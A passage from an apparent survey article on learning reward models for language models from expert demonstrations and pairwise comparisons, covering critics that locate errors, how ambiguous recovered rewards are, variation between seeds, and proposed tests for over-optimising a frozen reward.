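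To test whether the critic can find mistakes, the researchers changed one operator or number in each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions, then looked for the largest drop in score from one token to the next. In the best result, this drop fell within seven tokens of the change 86.1% of the time, against 56% by chance. A stricter test, which required the drop to fall within one token of the change, gave stronger evidence. The best critic that scored every token met this standard 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance.

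However, the planted mistakes resemble the corruptions in the critic's training data, and the paper's evidence on natural mistakes is limited to examples. It is also doubtful that the critic's score is a reward for each step. Training gives every token in a solution the same label, so an ideal critic's score at each token is roughly a forecast of whether the whole solution will be good. A drop in the forecast can locate a mistake, but a change in a forecast has the same form as potential shaping. The score estimates the value of the text so far and does not determine the reward for each step.

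### Demonstrations and comparisons

Most reward models for chat systems come from a different source. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. As Sun and van der Schaar explain, the usual behavioural model gives answer y the probability

1/(1 + exp(r(x, z) − r(x, y)))

of beating answer z to prompt x, so a lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time. Choosing is easier than writing a model answer, which makes comparisons cheaper to collect on a large scale, though they can be noisy.

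Comparisons leave rewards undetermined in some of the same ways as demonstrations. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the soft-optimal choice of answer. If annotators always prefer the same one of two answers, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is again infinite. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that many reward vectors explain the same comparison data.

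Expert demonstrations differ from annotators' comparisons mainly in what they show about bad answers. An expert who never writes an insult or a string of random letters provides no evidence about which is worse, whereas an annotator can compare them directly. A method that learns from demonstrations has to get bad examples elsewhere. R-AIRL gets them from the model's own mistakes and from corrupted solutions.

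Sun and van der Schaar also show that two ways of using demonstrations penalise different errors. Fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the expert to the model, while adversarial training minimises the divergence from the model to the expert. Suppose an expert gives two answers equally often and a model gives only the first. The fine-tuning measure is infinite because the model never gives the second answer, while the adversarial measure is only 0.69 because the expert also gives the first. The survey concludes that reward models are "not unique" and depend on such assumptions.

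*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models to show how ambiguous the recovered reward is. A wide posterior means that very different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Seeds and further optimisation

As of October 2026, no published study appears to test whether rewards recovered from expert text agree between training seeds, or whether answers stay good when a model keeps optimising a frozen reward of this kind. Li and colleagues train against a frozen reward but do not track answer quality as training continues.

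The closest evidence on how random seeds affect learned rewards comes from the work on pedestrians, where the rewards varied noticeably between seeds. Yet when Kim and colleagues trained on all the data, their method's accuracy differed by at most 0.005 across three seeds, so similar behaviour is poor evidence of similar rewards.

Recent work mostly avoids optimising a model against a frozen reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model and a critic together, using only expert answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) do the same with a separate judge, which estimates the probability that an answer came from the reference set. They use this probability as the reward instead of its log-odds, which have no upper limit and can make training unstable. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds.

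With capable judges and enough training, Bou and colleagues' method matched training with exact checks on multiplication, arithmetic puzzles and chemical formulas. But the judge keeps changing with the model, so these results provide little evidence about a reward that an engineer stores and reuses. Bou and colleagues also warn that fixed reward models are vulnerable to over-optimisation.

The missing tests would be fairly simple on tasks like these. With a discount factor of 1, shaping changes the total reward of every complete answer to a prompt by the same amount. Researchers could therefore remove its effect by adding up each answer's token rewards and subtracting the prompt's average, then compare the results between seeds. They could then freeze one of the rewards, keep training a model on it, and use the exact checks to see when the answers start to get worse.
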